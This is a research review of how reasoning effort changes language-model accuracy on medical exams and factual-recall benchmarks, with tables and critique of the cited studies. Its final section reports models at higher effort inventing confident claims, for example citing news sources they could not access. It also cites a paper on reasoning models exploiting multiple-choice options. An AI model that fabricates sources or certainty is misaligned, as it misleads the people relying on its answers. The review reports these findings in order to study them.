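Antaki, Mikhail and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of GPT-5 Frontier Models in Ophthalmology Question Answering*, used 260 four-option questions from the American Academy of Ophthalmology. The questions are behind a paywall, so they are less likely to be in the models' training data. The team ran three sizes of GPT-5 on each question, once at each effort level (low, medium and high). The table gives accuracy in percent.

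| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.0 | 95.4 | 96.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.7 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3 | 82.3 | 83.1 |

GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini each answered four more questions correctly at high effort than at low, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5-nano answered 15 more, and had gained 13 of those by medium effort. But nano at high effort still scored almost ten points below mini at low effort, so a larger model again helped more than a higher effort setting.

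The team also tried a minimal setting, at which the models wrote no reasoning tokens. All three models did worst at this setting in a trial of 26 questions, and the team left it out of the full test. Going from no reasoning to low effort probably did improve accuracy, but 26 questions are too few to measure by how much. GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, scored 86.5% on the full set, 8.5 points below GPT-5 at low effort, though GPT-5 is also a newer model with different training.

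Antaki and colleagues plotted accuracy against cost per question and judged GPT-5-mini at low effort the best value. GPT-5 at high effort was the most accurate setting. It was also the most expensive of the settings whose accuracy no cheaper setting matched. The older o1 at high effort cost more than several settings that scored higher.

### Diagnosis improves more than recall in GPT-5.2

In *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2's Instant and Thinking modes on a sample paper for MRCP Part 1, an exam British doctors take to specialize in internal medicine. They entered each of the 193 questions three times in each mode. They used a ChatGPT subscription with unlimited access to both modes, so the study doesn't include a cost per question. Instant answered 94.8% correctly and Thinking 97.2%, compared with a pass mark of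 about 62%.

Thinking was mostly more consistent than Instant. It gave at least one wrong answer on 11 questions, almost as many as Instant's 12, but it was wrong at least twice on only four questions, compared with Instant's nine. When each question is scored by whether most of its answers were right, Thinking did better on six questions and worse on one, which is not a statistically significant difference. Its advantage was significant in an analysis of all the individual answers.

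The team also sorted the questions by the clinical skill they test. Adding up its figures shows that the whole net gain came from questions about diagnosis, choice of investigation, and symptoms and signs. Instant made 25 mistakes in 213 answers to those questions, and Thinking made 11. In the other 366 answers, which covered basic science, causes of disease, management and similar topics, each mode made five mistakes.

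The apparent split between working out a case and recalling a fact may reflect how little room the recall questions left for improvement. Instant already answered every question about causes correctly. The 213 answers also come from only 71 questions, so a few hard questions could account for much of the difference.

Two reviewers, who did not know which mode had written each answer, classified the main error in every wrong one. Answers that misread or contradicted the question fell from nine with Instant to three with Thinking. Instant also overlooked a key detail three times and settled too early on a diagnosis three times, while Thinking did neither. But faulty chains of logic rose from one with Instant to three with Thinking. On a question about how a drug disturbs the body's electrolytes, Thinking identified the correct mechanism, dismissed it as "too trivial" and chose another. It got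 that question right once in three attempts, and Instant got it right twice.

Other comparisons of the two modes have had mixed results. Diyasena and colleagues cite one in which GPT-5 Thinking scored 96.5% on radiology questions based on clinical guidelines, compared with 88.5% for Instant. In another, GPT-5.2 Instant agreed with specialists' ratings of patients' fitness for anaesthesia slightly more often than Thinking did (75% compared with 68.8%).

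In *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models on European Gastroenterology Board-Style Questions*, reasoning models scored 83.4% on therapy questions and conventional models scored 75.8%, but no other clinical domain showed a significant difference. This conflicts less with the MRCP results than it seems, because GPT-5.2 made only one mistake in 75 MRCP answers about management, which left reasoning almost no room to help.

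### What extended thinking cost on orthopaedic questions

*Reasoning‐optimised large language models reach near‐expert accuracy on board‐style orthopaedic exams* (Diniz, Yokoe and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on 702 text-only questions. OpenAI's o3 got 93.6% right and GPT-4 got 69.7%. Errors therefore fell from 30.3% to 6.4%, a reduction of 79%. The paper gives the reduction as 34%, but that is the relative rise in accuracy. All the reasoning models beat GPT-4 by at least 14 points, and o3 led by more than 20 points at every difficulty level. But the GPT-4 version dates from June 2023, so the comparison also includes two years of other improvements.

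The team ran only Claude Opus 4 both with and without reasoning. With extended thinking and a 1,024-token budget, it wrote a median of 334 tokens, took 10.0 seconds and cost $29.90 per 1,000 questions. The published table lists $3.65 without extended thinking, which would make thinking about eight times as expensive.

That ratio is probably wrong, because three rows of the table appear to have the wrong labels. The slowest median time, 15.9 seconds, is listed for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the abstract but for Claude Sonnet 4 in the table. The rows labelled Gemini and Claude Opus 4 also have the same input token counts, which is unlikely for models from two companies that split text differently. If the labels have shifted, Claude Opus 4 without thinking wrote a median of four tokens, took 3.7 seconds and cost $6.18 per 1,000 questions, and with thinking it cost about five times as much.

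The extra spending seems to have produced a modest improvement at most. On 400 of the questions, the team asked each model how confident it was and calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the actual result. Lower is better, and the score reflects both accuracy and how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.094 with extended thinking and 0.115 without it, and the margins of error overlap.

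### Sorting medical questions into recall and reasoning

A more direct approach is to label each question before testing and measure the two groups separately. Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this for 11 medical test sets in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*. One of their recall questions asks which element causes blind staggers, a form of livestock poisoning. One of their reasoning questions describes a mechanic who becomes short of breath while repairing a neighbour's tractor and has contracted pupils and wheezing in both lungs. The solver has to infer the cause from these details, probably pesticide poisoning, before choosing a treatment.

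The team trained a small language model on expert labels from the MedXpertQA dataset to sort the questions. It classified only 32.8% of them as mainly testing reasoning. Medical exams may therefore test recall more than their long case histories suggest.

*MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports separate scores for MedXpertQA's own two question types, so its split does not depend on an automatic classifier. In the table below, the Llama and o4-mini results come from Thapa and colleagues, and the others come from Shao and colleagues. Scores are percentages, and the figures in brackets are the share of mistakes that disappeared.

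| Comparison | Recall questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct answer to step by step | 48.4 to 56.9 (16%) | 36.0 to 40.7 (7%) |
| GPT-4o to o4-mini | 73.0 to 77.0 (15%) | 58.5 to 68.9 (25%) |
| GPT-4o to o3-mini | 23.5 to 31.8 (11%) | 22.6 to 34.0 (15%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 | 23.3 to 37.7 (19%) | 19.0 to 37.4 (23%) |

Accuracy rose on both kinds of question in all four comparisons, which suggests that the benefit isn't limited to mathematics. Medical recall questions rarely require calculation, yet models made 11% to 19% fewer mistakes on them with more reasoning effort.

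The comparisons differ on whether reasoning or recall questions gain more. The trained reasoning models improved more on reasoning questions. The difference is large for o4-mini, but for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 it is only three to four points and could be chance. Llama, the only model tested by changing just the prompt, improved almost twice as much on recall, possibly because many of the reasoning questions were too hard for a model with eight billion parameters, whatever it wrote before answering.

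The Llama result isolates the effect of writing out steps. The other three results compare different models, so they show what a user gains by switching to a reasoning model, but only roughly how much the reasoning itself contributes. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 at least share a base model, but R1 had further training that could have improved its answers in other ways.

The labels are imprecise as well. The classifier agreed with the expert labels on 81% of test questions, and a medical expert who labelled the same questions agreed on 79%. Mislabelling mixes the two groups, which makes their gains look more alike than they are. A simple rule based on word count got 72% right, so the "reasoning" label partly reflects length, with longer questions more likely to receive it. A long case gives a model more details to overlook, and GPT-5.2 Thinking improved on the MRCP paper largely because it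 overlooked and misread fewer details.

Results on French medical questions are similar to those for the trained models in the table. *MediQAl* reports that conventional models scored about 5.5 points lower on multiple-choice questions that require reasoning than on those that test understanding. For reasoning models the gap was about two points, so their advantage over conventional models was larger on the reasoning questions. On questions without answer options, however, the gap was nearly the same for both, at 7.8 points for conventional models and 7.3 for reasoning models. Some of the advantage on reasoning questions may therefore come from comparing the options with the details of the case.

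### Forcing open models to reason for longer

The studies of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 compare a few settings, and the developer controls how long the model reasons at each. In *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula (2026) set minimum reasoning lengths themselves for Google's open Gemma models and MedGemma, a version with extra medical training. If a model's reasoning was too short, the software prompted it to keep reflecting until the total reached the minimum. The minimum ranged from 128 to 1,024 tokens, approximated by counting words.

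Models answered three sets of questions. MIRAGE combines 7,663 questions from existing medical tests. A second set has 655 questions from Israeli specialist exams, which models are less likely to have seen in training. PubMedQA has 1,000 questions about the findings of medical research, which models answered both with and without the relevant abstract. The table shows percent accuracy.

| Model and questions | Direct answer | Step by step | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
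|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B, MIRAGE | 59.9 | 61.7 | 58.1 | 65.1 | 75.1 | 80.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B, MIRAGE | 55.3 | 58.4 | 62.1 | 63.8 | 64.2 | 66.8 |
| Gemma-3 1B, MIRAGE | 34.6 | 27.7 | 37.1 | 37.9 | 41.4 | 46.2 |
| MedGemma 27B, Israeli exams | 48.1 | 54.5 | 51.0 | 51.1 | 56.9 | 60.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B, Israeli exams | 48.1 | 53.6 | 51.6 | 53.6 | 53.9 | 51.0 |
| MedGemma 27B, PubMedQA without abstract | 43.3 | 35.3 | 42.6 | 43.2 | 45.2 | 50.0 |
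| MedGemma 27B, PubMedQA with abstract | 74.7 | 77.4 | 76.1 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 70.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B, PubMedQA with abstract | 60.0 | 68.4 | 72.1 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 61.3 |

Without documents, reasoning raised MedGemma 27B's accuracy over a direct answer by 20 points on MIRAGE and 12 on the Israeli exams. Gemma-3 27B, which is the same size but lacks the medical training, gained 11.5 points on MIRAGE. Its accuracy on the Israeli exams stayed between 51% and 54% at every reasoning length, within the margin of error of about four points. Longer reasoning thus helped more when the model had more medical knowledge. No model reached the Israeli exams' 65% pass mark at any setting.

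Small models did worse with step-by-step reasoning alone than with direct answers. Gemma-3 1B lost almost seven points on MIRAGE this way, but it scored higher than with direct answers when it was repeatedly told to continue.

Another way to use more tokens is to generate five step-by-step answers and take the most common one. With this method, MedGemma 27B scored 76.9% on MIRAGE, compared with 61.7% for a single step-by-step answer, but used about five times as many tokens. Forcing 1,024 tokens of continuous reasoning did slightly better than taking the most common answer.

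### Whether the first step is the largest

The MedGemma and ophthalmology results appear to conflict on where the largest gain comes. On MIRAGE, MedGemma did no better with a minimum of 128 tokens than when it answered directly, but it gained ten points when the minimum rose from 256 to 512. In the ophthalmology results, GPT-5 at low effort was already within four questions of its best score.

The two findings may describe the same part of the curve. Low effort still involves reasoning, and a trained model can write a lot of it. Qwen3-14B, for example, wrote a median of 1,083 tokens on MMLU-Pro, slightly more than the highest minimum set for MedGemma. If GPT-5 writes several hundred tokens at low effort, most of MedGemma's curve would fit between GPT-5's minimal and low settings. In that case, the largest gain for a trained reasoning model on medical multiple-choice questions probably comes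 from moving from no reasoning to low effort, even though the first hundred tokens may add little.

The evidence for that is indirect. Antaki and colleagues tested minimal effort on only 26 questions, and Diyasena and colleagues compared two modes with no setting in between. GPT-5-nano also gained five points from low to medium, so a small model may need more than the lowest setting.

### When the model can read the source

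On PubMedQA, giving MedGemma 27B the abstract raised its accuracy on direct answers from 43.3% to 74.7%, a larger gain than any Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula got from longer reasoning. Once they had the abstract, all five models did best with ordinary step-by-step reasoning or a minimum of 128 to 256 tokens. When forced to reason for at least 1,024 tokens, they scored 7 to 13 points below their best.

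Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula attribute the loss to models revising correct answers they had taken from the abstract. MedGemma 4B, for instance, changed 13.2% of its initially correct answers. Taking the most common of five separate answers did not cause a similar loss, which suggests the harm came from prolonging a single line of reasoning.

These models normally stopped after 100 to 200 tokens, and telling them to keep reflecting may itself suggest that their answer so far is wrong. The loss may not carry over to models trained to reason at length, and Shao and colleagues' results suggest that it does not. Their PubMedQA questions average 316 tokens, so they presumably include the abstract. DeepSeek-R1 scored two points higher on them than DeepSeek-V3, and o3-mini scored the same as GPT-4o. For each pair, this was the smallest gain on any of nine medical tests.

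A reasoning model can also do well when given documents. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models on Anesthesiology Board-Style Questions*, Qwen3-32B scored 96% when given exactly the right passage, compared with 92% for Qwen2.5-72B, a conventional model more than twice its size. It also led when the material included distracting passages. Qwen3-32B is the newer model, however, so better training may explain its lead as much as reasoning does.

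## How reasoning helps a model recall a fact

Reasoning helped on medical recall questions and on SimpleQA Verified, even though most of these questions have no steps to work through. Recalling what year a chemist entered a hall of fame, for example, requires no calculation, so it is not obvious how generating more text could help.

Reasoning probably helps because models store many facts they can't produce when asked directly. Similarly, people can sometimes recall a name that's on the tip of their tongue by thinking about related things. In early 2026, two overlapping teams from Google Research and the Technion tested whether reasoning helps language models in a similar way.

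### The same models with reasoning on and off

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning off doesn't change a model's weights, so the model has the same stored knowledge in both modes. The models answered 2,000 questions without search, half from SimpleQA Verified and half from EntityQuestions, which fills in templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" The team used only four EntityQuestions templates, on authors, spouses, record labels and manufacturers, because their answers are hard to guess.

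Each model tried every question 100 times in each mode, and the team measured pass@k, the share of questions the model got right at least once in k attempts. This shows whether a model can reach the right answer at all. A model with a 1% chance of answering correctly on each attempt has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 attempts. If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, that falls to about 10%.

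Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions, and the gap often widened as the number of attempts grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, pass@k nearly doubled at some values of k. By contrast, earlier studies of mathematics and programming usually found that training a model to reason helped over a few attempts but not over many, which suggests that the training mostly made the model more likely to give answers it could already produce. On factual questions, reasoning seems to produce answers that the model would almost never give without it.

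SimpleQA Verified labels about a tenth of its questions as needing several steps or some reasoning. If reasoning helped by breaking questions down, these questions should have gained the most, but Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that they did. There are only about 100 of them, so the margins of error are wide and this is weak evidence on its own.

### Extra computation without content

Reasoning might help simply because each extra token gives the model another round of calculation. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer after replacing its reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% with the repeated phrase on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

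The model might do better with reasoning on just because it had more training in that mode. To check for this, the team also tried the phrase without repeating it. The repeated version did consistently better, so longer text helps even when it has no useful content.

One question was when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. With reasoning off, the model answered 2019. With reasoning on, it gave the correct year, 2018, although it only restated the question and planned a web search it couldn't carry out. It also answered 2018 with repeated filler of about the same length, but answered incorrectly with a single "Let me think."

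On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit of filler grew, with some fluctuation, up to about 2,048 tokens, then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. Filler did not match real reasoning at any length on the team's overall measure, a weighted average of pass@k gains that gives more weight to large numbers of attempts.

On single attempts, however, filler came close to normal reasoning, with which Flash scored 27.9% and 56.9% on slightly smaller sets of 975 and 961 questions. Filler therefore seems to have provided most of the benefit that a user would get from reasoning when asking only once.

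*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) also found that filler helps with questions that combine recalled facts, such as adding two numbers that the model has to recall. Fifty dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and 50 counting tokens raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. The filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer. That makes sense because a model's calculations for each token use only the text before it, so filler placed before a question can't help to process it.

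### Recalling related facts

Gekhman and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found few logical steps. The models mostly listed possible answers, described searches they might run and mentioned facts related to the question. The team suspected that those facts made the answer easier to recall, an effect they call factual priming.

To test this, they used a language model to extract the facts from Flash's reasoning. They removed facts that only repeated the question or that revealed either the correct answer or the one Flash had chosen. Then they asked Flash the question again with reasoning switched off and the remaining facts added to the prompt.

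Longer prompts also give a model more computation, so the team ran a control with a list of the same length that repeated "There is no factual information in the context." The real facts led to considerably higher pass@k than the control and recovered most of the gain from full reasoning. They worked even better when the team put them in place of the model's reasoning. On EntityQuestions, the short list then did as well as full reasoning with far fewer tokens.

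For example, Flash could not name the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. When the team removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and gave Flash the rest of the list with reasoning off, it still answered correctly. When given the meaningless control text instead, it named the seventh king.

The filter removed only statements that linked the answer to the question, so the answer could still appear elsewhere in the list and act as a hint. In a stricter version, the team removed every fact that mentioned the answer. The benefit shrank, but the facts still did considerably better than the control, so hints do not explain the whole effect.

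Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of reasoning to recalled facts, based on results over many attempts. For single attempts, the filler results suggest that extra computation matters at least as much. The two effects are hard to separate completely because writing down a fact takes tokens, which also add computation.

### When the recalled facts are wrong

The model produces these facts itself, so some are false. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check each one with web search. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was right in 41.4% of attempts in which every fact was correct and 26.4% of attempts with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

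Much of that gap probably comes from the questions, because a model that knows little about a subject is more likely both to invent facts about it and to answer wrongly. The team therefore compared attempts with and without a false fact on the same question, using only questions with at least ten of each. They plotted accuracy with a false fact against accuracy without one and fitted a line, which would have a slope of 1 if false facts made no difference. The slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions.

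If the line passes close to zero and the model answers a question correctly in 70% of attempts with correct facts, the model would answer it correctly in about 60% of attempts with a false one. This difference is much smaller than in the pooled results, and it may still be overstated, because chance variation in rates based on as few as ten attempts would also flatten the line. A false fact may also be a sign that an attempt has already gone wrong, rather than the cause.

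The team also estimated how accurate a system would be if it kept only attempts whose reasoning contained facts and got them all right. Accuracy would rise from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. But checking the facts depends on web search, and a system that can search could often just look up the answer. The team suggests using such checks in training, to reward reasoning that states correct facts.

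### Facts a model has stored but can't reach

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) used about 4.5 million responses to check which of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia were stored in each of 13 models. Gekhman and colleagues did not check which facts their models had stored.

The researchers tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the Wikipedia text leading up to that fact and asking it to continue, with thinking off. For example, one passage describes the Scottish band Love and Money, names three of its founders and stops just before the name of the bassist, Bobby Paterson. In a second version, the passage ends with a question about the missing name. The fact counts as stored if the model gets more than half of its gradable responses right in either version.

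To pass the stricter test of knowing the fact, the model has to answer four questions without the passage, again getting each right more than half the time. Two ask which bassist formed Love and Money with three members of another band, and two ask which band Paterson formed with them. Calderon and colleagues call the second kind reverse questions because the answer is the name that came first in the original text.

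The table shows the percentage of facts in each group for seven of the models. The last column, calculated from the published percentages, is the share of facts recalled with thinking among those the model had stored but could not recall directly.

| Model | Not stored | Stored but not recalled | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Recovered by thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 58% |
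| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.0 | 19.0 | 43.5 | 20.3 | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 34% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 21% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 4% |

GPT-5 had stored almost all the facts but could recall fewer than two thirds of them without thinking. With thinking, it could recall another fifth. Thinking helped much less with facts that a model had not stored, recovering at most about 20% of them, presumably through inference or educated guesses.

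Increasing the size of the Gemma model from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut the share of facts not stored from 85% to 23%. However, the larger model had more facts that it stored but failed to recall, even with thinking. The difference in storage fits the earlier results in which a larger model at low effort beat a smaller one at high effort, because reasoning helps a model recall facts it has stored and a smaller model has stored fewer.

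Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly as large a share of facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages (94.5%) as from the most-visited fifth (99.5%). But without thinking, it recalled only 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages, compared with 84.6% from the most-visited ones. Thinking added 20.1 points for the least-visited pages and 11.3 for the most-visited ones. Similarly, GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones.

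These figures probably overstate the recall problem most users would encounter. A model needs only one success to count as having stored a fact, but it must answer all four questions correctly to count as knowing it. Without thinking, the larger models failed in both directions on only 15% to 30% of the facts that counted as unknown. For most of the others, they could answer in one direction but not the other. Calderon and colleagues also chose facts that models had probably seen in training, so the share of facts not stored would be higher for obscure subjects.

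### Better recall or more varied guesses

Thinking could also raise scores by making a model's answers more varied, so that one is more likely to be right by luck. This matters for Gekhman and colleagues' results because 100 varied guesses at a year will often include the correct one.

Calderon and colleagues tested whether luck explained the gains by measuring how consistently models answered. Luck can increase the number of questions a model gets right once in eight attempts, but not the number it gets right nearly every time. For most of the models trained to reason, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, thinking increased both numbers.

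The three larger Gemma models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, answered more questions correctly at least once but fewer consistently, so their gains look more like varied guessing. Reasoning may therefore need dedicated training to reliably improve recall, though the Gemma models also differ from the others in size and in the rest of their training.

### Training a model to recall better

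Developers train reasoning mostly on mathematics and code, so models may not have learned the best way to reason about facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026) found slight evidence of this in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*. When they added "think step-by-step" to the prompt, all four reasoning models they tested became slightly more accurate on two sets of factual questions. For GPT-5.2, the gains were 0.7 and 1.1 points. On mathematics problems, the same phrase slightly lowered accuracy for three of the four models.

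They then trained gpt-oss-20b with reinforcement learning on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, rewarding only the answer and its format. The table gives percent accuracy when the model has no access to documents. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, while most questions in the other three sets require one.

| Test | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Reasoning on, after training |
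|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 45.2 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 24.6 | 30.7 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA | – | 25.5 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | – | 3.5 | 4.1 |

The gain on SimpleQA could be due to chance, perhaps because a model of this size has stored few of the obscure facts SimpleQA tests. The ten-point gain on TriviaQA may come partly from practice with that kind of question, so the four-point gain on Natural Questions is a better measure of how well the skill transfers.

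The model does not seem to have simply learned more trivia from reinforcement learning. When Ma and Hewitt trained it on the same questions and answers without reasoning, its TriviaQA accuracy fell to about 26%. Fine-tuning it on its own successful reasoning raised accuracy to 63.8%, but that gain was less than half the gain from reinforcement learning.

It is unclear what the trained model does differently. Its average reasoning on TriviaQA grew only from 94 to 107 tokens, and Ma and Hewitt saw no consistent improvement when they read it. In one example, the original model credited Rudyard Kipling's *Plain Tales from the Hills* to "Abdul Hamid" after several sentences of guesswork, while the trained model's entire reasoning was "Answer: Rudyard Kipling."

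Those 94 tokens had already raised the original model's accuracy by 15 points compared with no reasoning. A few sentences of reasoning may therefore provide most of the benefit on a plain factual question, while models typically write far more than that on MMLU-Pro.

### When the answer is on the page

All these gains are on questions where the model has to produce the answer itself. A multiple-choice question includes the answer, so the model only has to recognize it. If reasoning helps mainly by making facts easier to recall, it should help less on multiple-choice questions.

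Calderon and colleagues' results support this. They made a multiple-choice version of each question, with three plausible wrong options. Without options or thinking, nearly every model did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. With options, reverse questions were no harder, and nine of the 13 models did better on them than on direct ones. The options thus removed a difficulty that thinking would have helped the models overcome.

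Filler text also gives less consistent gains on multiple-choice tests. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) tested models without reasoning training, adding blank spaces between MMLU questions and the prompt for an answer. At the best length for each model, accuracy rose from 40.6% to 44.5% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 65.0% to 67.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, and by 0.25 points for Qwen2.5-32B. Gemma 3 4B lost at least two points at every length, and with very long filler, several models did no better than guessing. Carlon and colleagues likewise found that random tokens were a poor substitute for Qwen3-14B's own reasoning, though random text may distract a model more than blank spaces or "Let me think."

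But answer options also give a model more to reason about. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) gave 27 models the same questions from 15 tests, with and without options. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and the difference was even larger for reasoning models.

Guessing explains only part of the improvement from seeing answer options, because nearly every model gained more than blind guessing would have added. Reasoning models worked out an answer and then picked the closest option in only about 23% of the cases where they were right with options and wrong without them.

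The 30-to-40-point difference would probably be smaller for recall alone, because many of the questions were mathematical and the grading software could reject a correct written answer in an unexpected form. Still, reasoning may raise multiple-choice scores partly by helping the model make better use of the options, which would not help someone who asks the same question without them.

Balepur and colleagues found that without reasoning, GPT-5 Mini did about as well on SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test, when it saw only the answer options as when it also saw the question. With reasoning, it did noticeably better when it had the question.

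Short-answer results are therefore a better guide to ordinary use, where people rarely supply answer options. Raman and colleagues cite an analysis of shared chatbot conversations in which only 7.2% of the tasks resembled multiple-choice questions. The same short-answer results explain why reasoning can help with recall on exams such as MMLU-Pro, but they don't predict the size of the gain.

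## Why more reasoning stops adding correct answers

Reasoning helps a model recall facts that it has stored but can't produce immediately, but on most short factual questions, a few hundred tokens of reasoning bring nearly all the benefit. The broadest evidence for this comes from *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025), which tested 14 reasoning models closed-book and counted wrong answers separately from abstentions. The paper was first posted in September 2025 and later extended with runs up to March 2026.

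### Fourteen models without search

The team used 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric and all 824 from FRAMES. FACTS Parametric questions resemble web searches, such as "highest hockey stadium in india". Six models, including GPT-5 and o4-mini, have effort levels, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 accept a token budget. For five small open models, the team used budget forcing, adding "Wait" up to 12 times.

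The team told most models to answer only when sure and otherwise to write "I don't know". With that instruction, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer more than 80% of the questions, so the team dropped it for those two.

Six of the models can also run with little or no reasoning. The table compares each model's SimpleQA results in that mode and at its lowest reasoning setting. All values are percentages, and the last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

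| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 to 41.4 | 24.5 to 14.9 | 55 to 44 | 45 to 74 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 to 22.1 | 82.4 to 40.6 | 3 to 37 | 15 to 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 to 22.4 | 29.1 to 48.1 | 58 to 30 | 30 to 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 to 25.9 | 37.5 to 46.3 | 40 to 28 | 38 to 36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 to 3.3 | 77.1 to 30.0 | 19 to 67 | 5 to 10 |
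| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 to 3.4 | 48.6 to 33.1 | 47 to 64 | 8 to 9 |

GPT-5 doubled its accuracy with an average of 477 reasoning tokens and gave fewer wrong answers. On FRAMES, where each question combines several facts, its accuracy rose from 14.6% to 64.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash also gained almost ten points on SimpleQA, mainly because it answered more questions, and its answers were hardly more likely to be right. The two Qwen models declined to answer more often but got no more questions right, probably because they had stored few of the facts.

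Accuracy hardly changed beyond the lowest reasoning setting. o4-mini used over eight times as many tokens at high effort as at low effort and scored about the same on all three tests. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES from low to medium effort and nothing more at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than two points while its reasoning nearly tripled in length. Accuracy fluctuated without a clear trend in the models that the team forced to keep reasoning.

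The Gemini models improved for longer, with both gaining more than six points on SimpleQA as their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, then levelling off by 2,048. Zhao and colleagues found that the smallest budgets often cut off these models' reasoning before it was finished. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, it ran out after working out only the new birth year, and answered Harold Macmillan. With 512 tokens, it correctly answered Harold Wilson.

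With 800 questions, a score near 40% has a margin of error of about 3.4 points, so a flat line could hide a gain of two or three points. DeepSeek reported a gain too large to miss this way, almost 12 points for V4 Pro on SimpleQA Verified between high and max effort, but Zhao and colleagues did not test that model. DeepSeek's scores count only correct answers, so V4 Pro may have gained partly by declining fewer questions, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The two modes also differ in their training.

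Other recent models have levelled off by their top settings. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68% of questions correctly at max effort and 67% at xhigh. On an earlier version of the test, GPT-5.5 answered 57% correctly at xhigh and 56% at high.

### Fewer abstentions, more wrong answers

Accuracy stayed flat, but several models gave more wrong answers at higher effort. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b.

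Zhao and colleagues traced the increase in wrong answers to questions that the models had declined at lower effort. Of the SimpleQA questions that gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly at high effort but not at low, it had declined 95.0% at low effort and answered the other 5% correctly. On the other two tests, it had declined more than 85% of such questions at low effort.

The result shows where the new errors came from. It doesn't show that long reasoning rarely spoils a correct answer, because the model gets only a few percent of SimpleQA questions right and so had few correct answers to spoil.

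When asked what year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of an AI association, gpt-oss-20b at low effort considered several years and wrote "I don't know". At high effort, it suggested 2005, wrote repeatedly that it recalled seeing his name on that year's list, and answered 2005. The correct year is 1993. With 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash similarly declined to answer a question about a bail bond, but with 512 it wrote that CNN and *The New York Times* confirmed a figure of $2 million. It had no access to either source, and the bond was $3,000.

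Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, in which people look for support for what they already believe. As further evidence, they report that the wrong answer first appears 46% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's reasoning at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. These percentages are weaker evidence than the examples, because the reasoning at high effort is more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appears after more tokens than at low effort.

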